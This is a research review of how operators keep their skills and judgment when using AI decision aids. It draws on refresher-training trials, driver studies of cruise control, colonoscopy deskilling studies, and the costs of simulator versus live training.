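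Vogel and colleagues interpret the stable scores as a sign that participants had kept their skills, but acknowledge that they had no control group. The timing of the measurements further weakens this evidence. The first came six months after the course, so the scores could not show any earlier loss. Most groups then finished the refresher within a month, and their scores might have stayed the same without it. Shift work forced the researchers to drop the planned control group and a measurement straight after the course. Because of missing answers, most comparisons included fewer than 30 people.

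*What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the same two trials, is more positive than the German report. Its abstract states that the virtual-reality training led to fewer errors and that teamwork behaviour and awareness increased, but the statistical tests in the German report don't firmly support either claim. In deciding whether to buy similar training, the faster emergency response deserves more weight than the teamwork results.

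### Is any refresher better than none?

*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) is a scoping review of 58 documents published between 1972 and 2019, mostly about process industries and the military. A scoping review maps the research on a subject and does not necessarily combine the results into one estimate. The gaps in the experiments ranged from less than a week to three years, with an average of 17 weeks.

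The evidence suggests that practice usually helps, and that cheaper formats mainly preserve knowledge. The review concludes that any refresher is better than none, but this is too strong for skill, since symbolic rehearsal did not help gas production on the contingent task. The review also describes an experiment in which watching videos of good and bad performance during the gap did not reduce skill loss, though it did help people with a new situation.

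Practice protects some parts of a job less than others. In one project in the review, the skill that declined most despite practice was a simple, standardised one that the operators had used more than any other. Refresher training that covered only the difficult parts of the job would have missed it.

People may also need different formats. The review describes an experiment in which people with a good memory for new material gained most from symbolic rehearsal alone, and it recommends more hands-on practice for those who retain less. Trainers could reasonably try this, but one experiment is weak evidence for sorting staff by a memory test.

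The reviewers found no studies of refreshers for whole teams on complex tasks. Teams can lose coordination as well as individual skill, so a radar crew may still work badly together even if each member has passed a refresher. The Covestro trial came later but had no control group, so it adds little evidence on team refreshers.

### Training to a standard

Most of these refreshers lasted for a set time or a set number of attempts. Some people would have been ready after ten minutes, and others still weren't ready after thirty. The alternative, which medical educators call competency-based or mastery training, is to set a standard and let each person practise until they meet it. Training times then vary, but if the test is sound, everyone finishes with at least the required performance.

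*Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills*, a meta-analysis by Vermylen, Cohen, Cook and colleagues (November 2025), found that medical simulation training with a required standard produced much greater skill than simulation training without one. The benefits for clinicians' behaviour at work and for patients were small, and few studies had measured them. An older analysis of 12 randomised trials, with 239 trainees in total, found that training people to a measured standard reduced errors by 60% and the time they needed by 15%, compared with ordinary simulation training.

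Some of the advantage of training to a standard may come from extra practice, since people who must pass before they can stop may train for longer. A trainer might accept the extra time, but a fair test of the standard itself would give both groups the same average training time. The evidence also concerns medical procedures, such as inserting a tube into a vein, where an assessor can score each step, so applying it to refreshers for judging an aid's advice is an inference.

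A standard for an AI aid would need two parts, or operators could pass by rejecting everything. For example, an operator might have to catch at least 9 of 10 planted errors and accept at least 36 of 40 correct outputs. Ten errors are few enough for luck to matter. Ignoring the second part, an operator who catches only 70% of errors in the long run has a 15% chance of catching at least nine:

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

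If that operator keeps taking new tests without improving, they have a 38% chance of passing at least one of the first three. Their chance of passing both of the first two is only about 2%, while an operator who catches 95% of errors would pass both about 84% of the time. Requiring two passes in a row is therefore a much better check, but it takes twice as many cases.

A standard also doesn't determine how long operators will stay proficient. Trainers who want the skill to last through a gap need to set the pass mark higher than the job requires, to allow for forgetting.

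### Refreshers for reliance on an AI aid

Researchers in the Bochum and chemical-industry trials measured whether participants remembered a procedure, handled an emergency or reported better teamwork. Participants did not have to judge advice from an AI aid, so an operator could do well on all of these measures and still accept a wrong recommendation.

The plant procedures also had a correct sequence that people could learn. In *Cognitive Readiness*, Kluge (2016) distinguishes rare situations that a written procedure covers, such as a start-up, from ambiguous ones that require problem-solving. A wrong output from an aid can be harder to handle than either, because it may look like an ordinary case. The students in Bochum knew when it was time to start the plant, but a radiologist looking at a cancer that the aid has not marked gets no signal to use the skills practised in a refresher.

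Practice with planted errors is the most promising format for such a refresher, because the operator has to find the problem as well as respond to it. But operators in a refresher will probably expect errors and look harder than usual. A high score would show that they can catch errors when looking for them, but it might be a poor predictor of whether they will check for errors on an ordinary shift six months later.

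In the controlled trials, each group had only one refresher and was tested no more than three weeks later. Nobody compared one long refresher with several short ones, or tested whether the gap before a second refresher could be longer than the gap before the first. The participants in these trials were students and apprentices, so experienced operators might need less practice, or might need more to break habits formed with an older version of the aid.

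## Field studies of users over months of work with automation

The refresher trials followed students and apprentices for a few weeks. Other studies have followed drivers and doctors for months or years, mostly in real cars and clinics. These studies show what happens to mental models and unaided skill while people keep using automation, but they provide much less evidence about people who stop work altogether.

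### Limits that drivers never met

Adaptive cruise control has sensors that can't handle every situation, so drivers, like operators of decision aids, have to know when to take over. Beggiato and Krems published a simulator experiment in 2013 on how that knowledge changes with use. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment.

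Researchers divided 51 drivers into three matched groups. One group read a correct description of the system, another read a description that left out its problems, and the third read about problems that never occurred. All the drivers then used the system on the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks.

With use, all three groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Problems that drivers had read about but never met tended to drop out of their mental models. The drivers also had a visual side task, and were expected to do less of it when they anticipated trouble. Correctly informed drivers did less of it when a known problem was likely, while those given the idealised description did so only after meeting the problem once. Drivers who had read about non-existent problems were already less watchful by the second drive.

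Those drivers were right to forget the warnings, because the warnings were false. But they couldn't have learned this from experience, since a true warning about something rare is also followed by a long run of uneventful drives.

Trust grew steadily among the drivers who had been correctly informed about the system, even though they encountered its problems. It fell steadily among those who had read the idealised description, and didn't recover. Giving operators a frank list of an aid's failures may therefore harm trust less than letting them discover the failures themselves.

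Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, moved to real roads. Fifteen drivers new to the system read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their learning followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. For something that falls with practice, such as errors, the formula is

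errors on drive n = errors on drive 1 × n⁻ᵇ

If b were 0.32, errors would fall to 80% of their starting level by the second drive, 64% by the fourth and 51% by the eighth. They would keep falling after that, but the improvement would soon become too small to notice. Beggiato and colleagues found that learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving.

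None of these declined over the remaining drives, but drivers tended to forget limits that they had read about and did not later encounter. This time the limits came from the manual of a real car. The route never changed, so the later drives probably offered few new situations. An operator who sees similar cases every day could also become fluent and trusting while forgetting the exceptions. Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodic reminders of a system's limits, though they didn't test any.

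### Six months with a new car

*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The study was done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity. It recruited 39 owners, and the 37 who completed it took the same test six times over about six months. The test had 8 true-or-false questions about what the system does and 15 about its limits, and owners rated their confidence in their answers.

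| Week | Functions correct | Limits correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

Owners' knowledge of the limits improved by 8.4 percentage points, or little more than one question in 15, and the change fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Most of the improvement came in the first four weeks. Confidence rose by 13.5 points (p < 0.001) and was still rising after knowledge had levelled off. Taking the same test six times may have prompted some owners to look up the answers, so owners who are not tested may learn even less.

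Carney and colleagues then grouped the owners by their final scores and confidence. The largest group, of 12 people, averaged 67% on the test and 90% on confidence. Since the first test, their scores had fallen by 3.6 points while their confidence had risen by 18.5. The two high-scoring groups had improved by 15 and 25 points. Grouping people by their final scores exaggerates these differences, because anyone who did well on the last test by chance is more likely to appear to have improved. The confident low scorers are still a concern, since they would see no reason to ask for a refresher.

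At the end, 27 of the owners drove a simulator in which the cruise control failed to respond to hazards. The researchers analysed three of these: a car ahead drifting towards the shoulder, a slow motorcycle, and roadworks in the lane. Owners' final test scores did not predict how quickly they braked or steered in any of them (p = 0.90, 0.12 and 0.89).

Carney and colleagues blame the small sample. With 27 people, the study had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was strong, about 0.5 or higher. When they added drivers from an earlier study, higher scorers responded faster in all three events. But researchers in that earlier study had used screening and training to create one group with strong mental models and one with weak ones. The training could have improved both scores and reactions, even if the scores couldn't show which of two equally trained drivers would react faster.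 An employer testing staff who have all taken the same course needs a test that can predict differences between equally trained people.

After six months, the owners knew more than the weak group but less than the strong group, whose training had been short but thorough. They also reacted significantly more slowly than the strong group to the motorcycle, but not to the other two hazards. Some of the strong group's advantage may come from the screening. Even so, a short course on a system's limits may teach more than half a year of ordinary use. The owners did not drive the simulator at the start, so it is unclear whether their reactions had improved.

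### Written tests for operators

These results suggest some changes to the usual annual quiz, though applying them to operators of AI aids is an inference. An operator who answered all 8 questions about functions but only 8 of the 15 about limits would score 70% overall, which many employers would accept, so the questions about limits need their own pass mark. Asking operators to rate their confidence in each answer would also help, because those who are certain of a wrong answer need attention sooner than those who are unsure.

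A low score is probably more informative than a high one. The drivers who had not been told about the cruise control's problems didn't watch for them until they had encountered them, so an operator who can't name a limit is unlikely to be watching for it. A high score shows only that the operator can recall the limit when asked. A radiologist may know that the program is weak on poor images and still not notice that the image on the screen is one of them, and only cases with planted errors test whether the radiologist notices.

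### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Performance on these tasks was related to how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying.

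This fits the older spacecraft experiment, in which manual control skills lasted longer than procedural ones. Of the tasks that gave the pilots trouble, recognising a failed instrument is the closest to catching an aid's error. But Casner and colleagues had no measurements from before the pilots began using automation, so they could not tell how much skill each pilot had lost, or whether some had never been good at these tasks. Haslbeck and Hoermann's 2016 study of airline pilots, by contrast, is often cited as evidence that automation has eroded manual control.

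### Colonoscopy before and after an AI aid

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. AI aids mark suspected growths on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The aid switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the endoscopists still did many examinations without it. The study compared the three months before the aid arrived with the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations under the new arrangement.

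| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the aid | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After, aid off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After, aid on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Without the aid, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The fall in detection was very uneven, however. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's fall could easily be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Nothing suggests that AI affects women differently. A group with an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a more ordinary rate in the next, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started highest.

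### Objections to the Polish study

The most serious objection is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. The reason for the examination was not recorded in 37% of the cases analysed, so statistical adjustment could only partly correct for the change in patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

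The endoscopists may also have worked faster, but nobody can check because the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the colon while pulling the camera out.

The results with the aid on give a further reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such aids raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. If patients and skill had stayed the same, the Polish centres might have expected a rate of about 36% with the aid on. They got 25.3%, which is lower than the endoscopists' rate before they had the aid. A simple explanation would be that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them may also have become worse at working without the aid. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

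*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats a weaker objection, that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. It fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost exactly the same proportion as the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, accept the finding but argue that people naturally practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and focus on other parts of the job. They consider this dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool is off or wrong. They recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. But the Polish endoscopists already worked without the aid in nearly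 half of their examinations. If their decline was real, this was not enough to prevent it, and scheduled practice may also need scoring and feedback.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying to a letter from van de Sande and colleagues, describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for properly controlled trials.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested what happens when the aid is removed. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 examinations, first without the aid, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

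| Endoscopists | Before | With the aid | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced group appeared to keep some of its gain mostly because three of its seven endoscopists, all with below-average rates at the start, did very few examinations in the last phase. Adjusting for differences between endoscopists almost eliminated the gain (odds ratio 1.03, 95% CI 0.79 to 1.34).

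The result for the experienced group is reassuring but not conclusive. The odds ratio was 0.93, but its 95% confidence interval (0.76 to 1.12) includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The aid had also made no significant difference to this group while it was on, and if these doctors took little notice of it, they would have had little reason to change how they worked.

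Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may result from using the aid on other days and disappear after the aid is removed. In Japan, however, endoscopists worked both with and without an aid over the same period, and their unaided detection did not decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre where half of the examination rooms had the aid. Over three years, they compared 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

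The researchers tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when results are above a target and falls when they are below. In a simple version with a target of 25%, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. Endoscopists who started with detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve in examinations without the aid, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

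An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the aid on the research team. The study also had no group of endoscopists who never used the aid. Growing experience over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill, and a dip in the first few months might not stand out. Still, the Japanese and Norwegian results suggest that routine use of these aids is unlikely to cause a large, lasting loss of skill.

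### Forgetting, less attention or different patients

A fall in unaided detection can have at least three causes, and each should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | Daily work, aid off | Daily work, aid on | Fixed set of old cases, aid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Falls | Falls less | Falls |
| Less attention without the aid | Falls | Little change | May not fall, because people try harder in a test |
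| Patients with fewer adenomas | Falls | Falls | No change |

Forgetting is the least likely explanation for the Polish result. The endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience and were still doing hundreds of unaided examinations between them. The monthly loss rates from retention studies apply to gaps without practice, and these doctors had no such gap.

Reduced attention is a more plausible explanation for the fall in adenoma detection. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and others in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when an aid was on. If that habit carried over to days without the aid, they could miss adenomas they were able to recognise. But the eye-tracking result concerns aided examinations, and nobody tracked the Polish endoscopists' eyes. The detection rate was also low with the aid on, which suggests that the patients were different. That difference probably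 accounts for at least part of the fall.

A radiology department could separate these causes with a fixed set of archived mammograms. Radiologists would read some of them unaided before the department introduced the aid, and comparable ones every few months afterwards. A falling score would suggest forgetting. If the score held steady while unaided detection in daily work fell, the department would look at attention and changes in its patients.

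### Trials that take the AI away

Randomised experiments remove the case-mix problem, because everyone gets the same final test. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in total. Some could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, and the others worked alone. The AI group then lost access without warning, and everyone got three more problems. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

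| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| 2, fractions | AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| 3, reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

The first experiment overstates the effect. It excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers, so 97% of the AI group stayed in the analysis, compared with 74% of the others. The second experiment screened people with a test before anyone had AI help. The effect shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

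Participants who had the AI got less practice at the problems and may have been less willing to make an effort once it was gone. They can't have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Because people chose how to use the AI, the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

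Participants' pay did not depend on accuracy, and they were told there was no penalty for wrong answers. A radiologist has far stronger reasons to keep trying. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did pay for performance. In it, 1,174 adults in Argentina worked on a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used the AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. Incentives may explain the different result, but so may the test, which covered the problem participants had just worked on with the AI rather than a new one.

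Within the AI group, follow-up scores were much higher only among heavy users who had also put sustained effort into the task. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two further studies, again without showing that engagement was the cause. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen to ask for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 among those who hadn't, but weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help.

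Other trials involved people who were still learning. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a field experiment in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised nearly 1,000 high-school students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their later exam results by 17%. A student who never learned a method is in a different position from a radiologist who learned it years ago. According to the review, a drop straight after the AI is removed may also reflect motivation or the sudden change in conditions, and little is known about how long such effects last. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the drop would last even until the next day.

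### Failure-free use and time away

None of these studies followed people who had stopped doing the job. The car owners kept driving, and the endoscopists kept examining patients. Even the endoscopists in Norway kept practising after they lost the aid, and an average over that whole phase could hide poor performance at the start.

The closest example of a skill left completely unused comes from accounting. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than ten years. When the system was taken away, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Although they had kept working, their retention interval for those tasks was as long as the system had been doing them. An operator whose aid never fails or goes offline could lose unaided skill in the same way.

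Time away may affect trust in the aid differently. In Lebiere and colleagues' memory model, yesterday's success counts ten times as much as a 100-day-old failure, and daily work keeps adding successes. If the operator instead goes on leave for 300 days, the success will be 301 days old and the failure 400. Both memories will be faint, but the success will count only about 1.15 times as much as the failure.

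If the model is right, operators returning from leave could be more cautious about the aid than colleagues who had used it every day, but slower and less skilled at the task. The colleagues would have forgotten more about where the aid fails, so the two groups would need different refreshers. Nobody has tested this prediction. A researcher could do so by giving both groups the same planted errors on the day the operators return from leave.

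## How simulator sessions compare with live exercises in transfer, realism and cost

An operator returning from leave could practise in a simulator, on real equipment under supervision, or both. Simulator time is usually cheaper and safer, but it is worth paying for only if people can use what they learn on the real job. Researchers have measured this transfer mostly in pilots, so applying their results to operators of AI aids in this section is an inference.

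### A transfer experiment

In a transfer experiment, one group of beginners trains only in the aircraft until each person can fly to a set standard. Another group spends some hours in a simulator and then trains in the aircraft to the same standard. The transfer effectiveness ratio is then:

(live hours needed without the simulator − live hours needed with it) / simulator hours

In one early experiment, student pilots who spent 11 hours in the AN-T-18 ground trainer needed 9 fewer hours in the air to pass their flight check, a ratio of about 0.8 flying hours saved per trainer hour. Eleven hours in another trainer, the GAT-1, saved 11 hours of flying, a ratio of 1.0. The ratio can be negative if students pick up habits in the simulator that take extra flying to correct.

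*The Cost-Effectiveness of Military Training*, by Orlansky, String and Chatelier, collects 34 ratios of flight time saved to simulator time from flight-training studies between 1967 and 1977. The ratios ranged from −0.4 to 1.9 with a median of 0.48, so an hour in the simulator typically saved about half an hour in the air. *An Overview of Military Training* (Fletcher and Chatelier, 2000) gives the median as 0.45.

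The range of ratios matters more than the median to someone choosing a simulator. Fletcher and Chatelier cite a 1979 study of a single helicopter simulator that found 24 ratios between 0 and 2.8, depending on the skill. The ratio also depends on the course. *Optimizing Simulator-Aircraft Mix for U.S. Army Initial Entry Rotary Wing Training* (Stewart, Dohme and Nullmeyer, 1999) cites a 1977 review in which the median ratio was 1.00 for programmes with a properly designed simulator syllabus and 0.43 for those without one. A manager who buys a simulator with a good published ratio may therefore get a much worse ratio with a different course.

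Equipment repair is closer to an AI aid operator's work than flying is, because technicians have to diagnose faults. Fletcher and Chatelier summarise 11 studies in which technicians trained on simulated equipment and took their final test on real equipment. These technicians scored 0.4 SD higher than those who had trained on real equipment for about the same time, and their training cost about 40% as much to run. Instructors can quickly plant a fault in simulated equipment, whereas wear on a real broken part can reveal the fault. That might explain the better scores, but apparently nobody had tested whether practice on more faults improved training when Orlansky and colleagues wrote in the early 1980s.

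### The break-even ratio

Each simulator hour saves some live time, and the value of that time has to exceed the cost of the simulator hour. Callender, in *Transfer and Cost Effectiveness as Guides to Simulator/Flight Training Device Use*, derives the rule:

transfer effectiveness ratio > cost of a simulator hour / cost of a live hour

If an aircraft costs $100 an hour and a simulator costs $50, the ratio has to be above 0.5 for the simulator to save money. Callender cites a study of beginner pilots in which most tasks had positive ratios but more than half fell below 0.5. At those prices, a flying school would save money by teaching those tasks in the aircraft, even though the simulator helped students learn them.

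The rule requires a ratio based on hours, but some studies count attempts. Suppose each practice landing takes six minutes in the air and three in a simulator that can jump back to the final approach. If one simulator landing saves half a landing in the air, the ratio is 0.5 in attempts but 1.0 in hours.

Time per attempt could matter much more for operators who need to practise catching an aid's errors. If the aid is wrong in 1% of cases, an operator will meet ten errors in about 1,000 cases of ordinary work. A simulator session with errors in one case in five would include ten in about 50 cases. If catching a planted error taught the operator as much as catching a real one, each simulator case would give as much practice at catching errors as 20 ordinary cases. If it taught only a tenth as much, each simulator case would still be equivalent to two ordinary ones.

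An instructor could remove most of that advantage by planting errors in a live exercise as well. This is easy enough for a radar crew tracking friendly aircraft, but a hospital would struggle to justify deleting a mark from a real patient's mammogram.

### Where to stop

The first few simulator hours usually save the most live training time. Povenmire and Roscoe gave four groups of student pilots 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the GAT-1 trainer alongside lessons in a Piper Cherokee, a light aircraft, and found that each additional trainer hour tended to save less flying time. According to Stewart and colleagues, a later model of the results estimated that students needed 44.3 flying hours without the trainer and 37.6 with more than ten hours in it. That limits the saving to 6.7 flying hours, so 11 trainer hours would save at most 0.61 flying hours each. The earlier experiment had found a ratio of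 1.0 for the same number of hours in the same type of trainer.

An hour in the GAT-1 trainer cost 73% as much as an hour in the Cherokee aircraft. By about the fourth hour, another hour in the trainer saved less than 0.73 of a flying hour, so it cost more than it saved. Students in two of the groups continued well beyond that point.

The cumulative ratio, which covers the whole course, can hide this. It divides all the live time saved by all the simulator time used, while the incremental ratio does the same for only the latest block of simulator time. Stewart and colleagues illustrate the difference with invented figures. The last column below adds a cost calculation, assuming each trial costs $100 in the aircraft and $50 in the simulator.

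| Simulator trials | Aircraft trials saved | Cumulative ratio | Incremental ratio | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $500 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.60 | $600 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.40 | $500 |
| 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.20 | $200 |
| 50 | 23 | 0.46 | 0.10 | −$200 |

The break-even ratio is 0.5. A manager who looked only at the cumulative ratio would buy 40 trials and save $200, but stopping at 20 would save $600. Managers should use the incremental ratio to decide where to stop, because it falls below 0.5 in the third block. If a simulator trial cost only $8, all five blocks would be worthwhile.

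Savings don't always shrink so quickly. Stewart and colleagues describe a trial at the US Army's course for pilots qualifying on the Apache attack helicopter. The usual course had about 28 simulator hours and 45 flying hours, while the trial course had 56 simulator hours and 25 flying hours. The extra 28 simulator hours therefore saved 20 flying hours (an incremental ratio of 0.71) and an estimated $70,000 per pilot at 1997 prices.

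Finding the best point to stop simulator training requires several groups with different amounts of simulator time, which few employers could afford. Fletcher and Chatelier discuss asking experts to estimate the trade-off instead. This is much cheaper, but the estimates may be inaccurate, so they suggest giving the experts a small amount of good data to work from.

### What an hour costs

Orlansky and colleagues compared the hourly operating costs of 42 military aircraft with those of their simulators in 1980 and 1981. The median ratio of simulator cost to aircraft cost was 0.08, down from 0.12 in 1975 and 1976. At the median transfer ratio of 0.48, 100 simulator hours would have saved 48 flying hours and cost as much as 8. These costs covered only fuel, oil and spare parts. Stewart and colleagues give some less favourable comparisons.

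| Aircraft | Live hour | Simulator hour | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pave Low special-operations helicopter, 1993 | $3,100 | $800–1,000 | 0.26–0.32 |
| US Army training helicopter, 1999 | About $400 | About $75 | 0.19 |
| Piper Cherokee, early 1970s | Not given | Not given | 0.73 |

Military flying is expensive. The US Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Reimbursable Rates* set the hourly charge for other defence users from October 2025 at $17,602 for the Navy's F-35C fighter and $25,277 for the older F/A-18C. The department's *FY 2024 Reimbursable Rates* list $7,486 an hour for the P-8A patrol aircraft and $3,555 for the T-6B, a small training aircraft.

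These are charges for borrowing an aircraft. The form for calculating them in the Department of Defense's *DoD Financial Management Regulation* (1998) includes fuel, repairable parts, depot maintenance, crew salaries and use of the aircraft itself. Orlansky counted only fuel, oil and parts, so comparing the new rates with the old ratios would be misleading. The new rates do show how much the break-even point depends on the aircraft. A simulator costing $2,500 an hour would break even at a transfer ratio of 0.10 against the F/A-18C and 0.70 against the T-6B.

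Most of the cost of training a radiologist is probably the radiologist's time, which is the same in both settings. Suppose an hour of that time costs $200, simulator software adds $20, and a staged outage of the aid adds $100 for a supervisor and delays. The ratio of simulator cost to live cost is then 220 / 300, or 0.73, the same as for the Piper Cherokee. But the radiologist also reads real exams during the outage, and if that work is worth more than $80 an hour to the hospital, the live exercise is cheaper. The main reason to buy the simulator would then be the chance to practise on planted errors.

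### What the hourly figures leave out

An hourly operating cost usually leaves out the purchase price. According to Orlansky and colleagues, the US Navy's simulator for the P-3C patrol aircraft cost $4.2 million and saved $2.5 million a year, so it paid for itself in 1.7 years. An airline's simulator paid for itself in about eight months. Both results depended on heavy use. The purchase price of a $1 million simulator that lasts ten years adds $200 to the cost of each training hour if operators use it for 500 hours a year, and $2,000 if they use it for 50.

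Other costs are easy to overlook:

- **Upkeep and updates.** Each new version of the aid needs a matching update to the simulator, and probably new training cases.
- **Instructors.** Someone has to choose the cases, watch the session and explain the errors. A simulator without an instructor costs less per hour but may teach less.
- **Travel.** A shared regional simulator may be cheap to run but take each operator away for a day.
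- **Operators' time.** Military planners can price it from the Department of War's *FY 2027 Military Composite Standard Pay and Reimbursement Rates*, which apply from October 2026.

Live training also has hidden costs. *Defining the Training Mix* (Colegrove, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) lists practice ranges, targets, equipment that imitates enemy radar, and aircraft to play the enemy.

Live training can also be cut to save money before the simulator meant to replace it is ready. *Finding the Right Balance* (Schänk, Thie and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Navy, reports that Britain's Royal Air Force cut each pilot's annual flying in the Hawk training jet from 140 hours to 102 to pay for a simulator that would replace the other 38, but the simulator took seven years to arrive.

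Estimates of savings can also assume that skill is unaffected. Morelle (2016), in *Live Versus Virtual*, estimated that an hour in an Apache costs about $3,998 more than an hour in its simulator, and that a moderate shift towards simulators would save the US Army $76.2 million a year "without degrading proficiency". However, he modelled only hours and prices and did not measure pilots' proficiency.

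### Fighter crews and submarine hunters

Schänk and colleagues studied how qualified Navy crews maintained their skills, which is closer to refresher training than most transfer research is. Fighter pilots used simulators for about one hour a month. In the months before a deployment, crews of P-3C submarine-hunting aircraft spent more than 14 hours a month practising flying in simulators and more than 6 practising tactics.

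Fighter pilots had several reasons to avoid the simulators. They could use them mainly in the evenings and at weekends, the software was often older than that in their aircraft, and a session usually earned less credit towards readiness than a flight. Fighter pilots also respond to acceleration and the view outside, which a simulator reproduces poorly. P-3C crews had better access, and much of their work is interpreting signals on a screen.

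Radar operators and radiologists have more in common with the submarine hunters than with fighter pilots. Most of what they respond to is already on a screen, so a simulator can reproduce more of their job. This suggests that simulators should suit operators of AI aids better than they suit fighter pilots.

Hours of use don't measure how much a crew learns, though. Schänk and colleagues concluded there was no sound basis for judging how much simulators contributed to pilots' proficiency. A review they cite found only 13 studies of transfer from simulators between 1986 and 1997, many with weak methods and none on complex piloting skills. Navy readiness scores didn't help either, because they recorded only whether a crew had met a minimum standard.

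Destroyer crews fed recorded submarine signals into their own ship's sonar, at sea or in port, so they worked with real equipment and their usual colleagues, and only the target was artificial. This method could suit AI aids particularly well. A hospital could add archived exams, some with planted errors, to a radiologist's normal worklist. The radiologist would not know which exams were tests, so the results would show whether they check the aid on an ordinary day. The hospital would need a reliable way to keep the test exams out of patients' records.

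### British ratings and an American survey

Schänk and colleagues also report an experiment by Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. Experienced pilots tried a prototype simulator and rated how well it, existing simulators and real aircraft could support training in various tasks. Existing simulators scored badly. Aircraft scored well for formation flying, low-level flying and overall situational awareness, but poorly for communications jamming and countermeasures against missiles. The prototype scored above 50% for almost every task, with its highest scores in the tasks where aircraft scored lowest.

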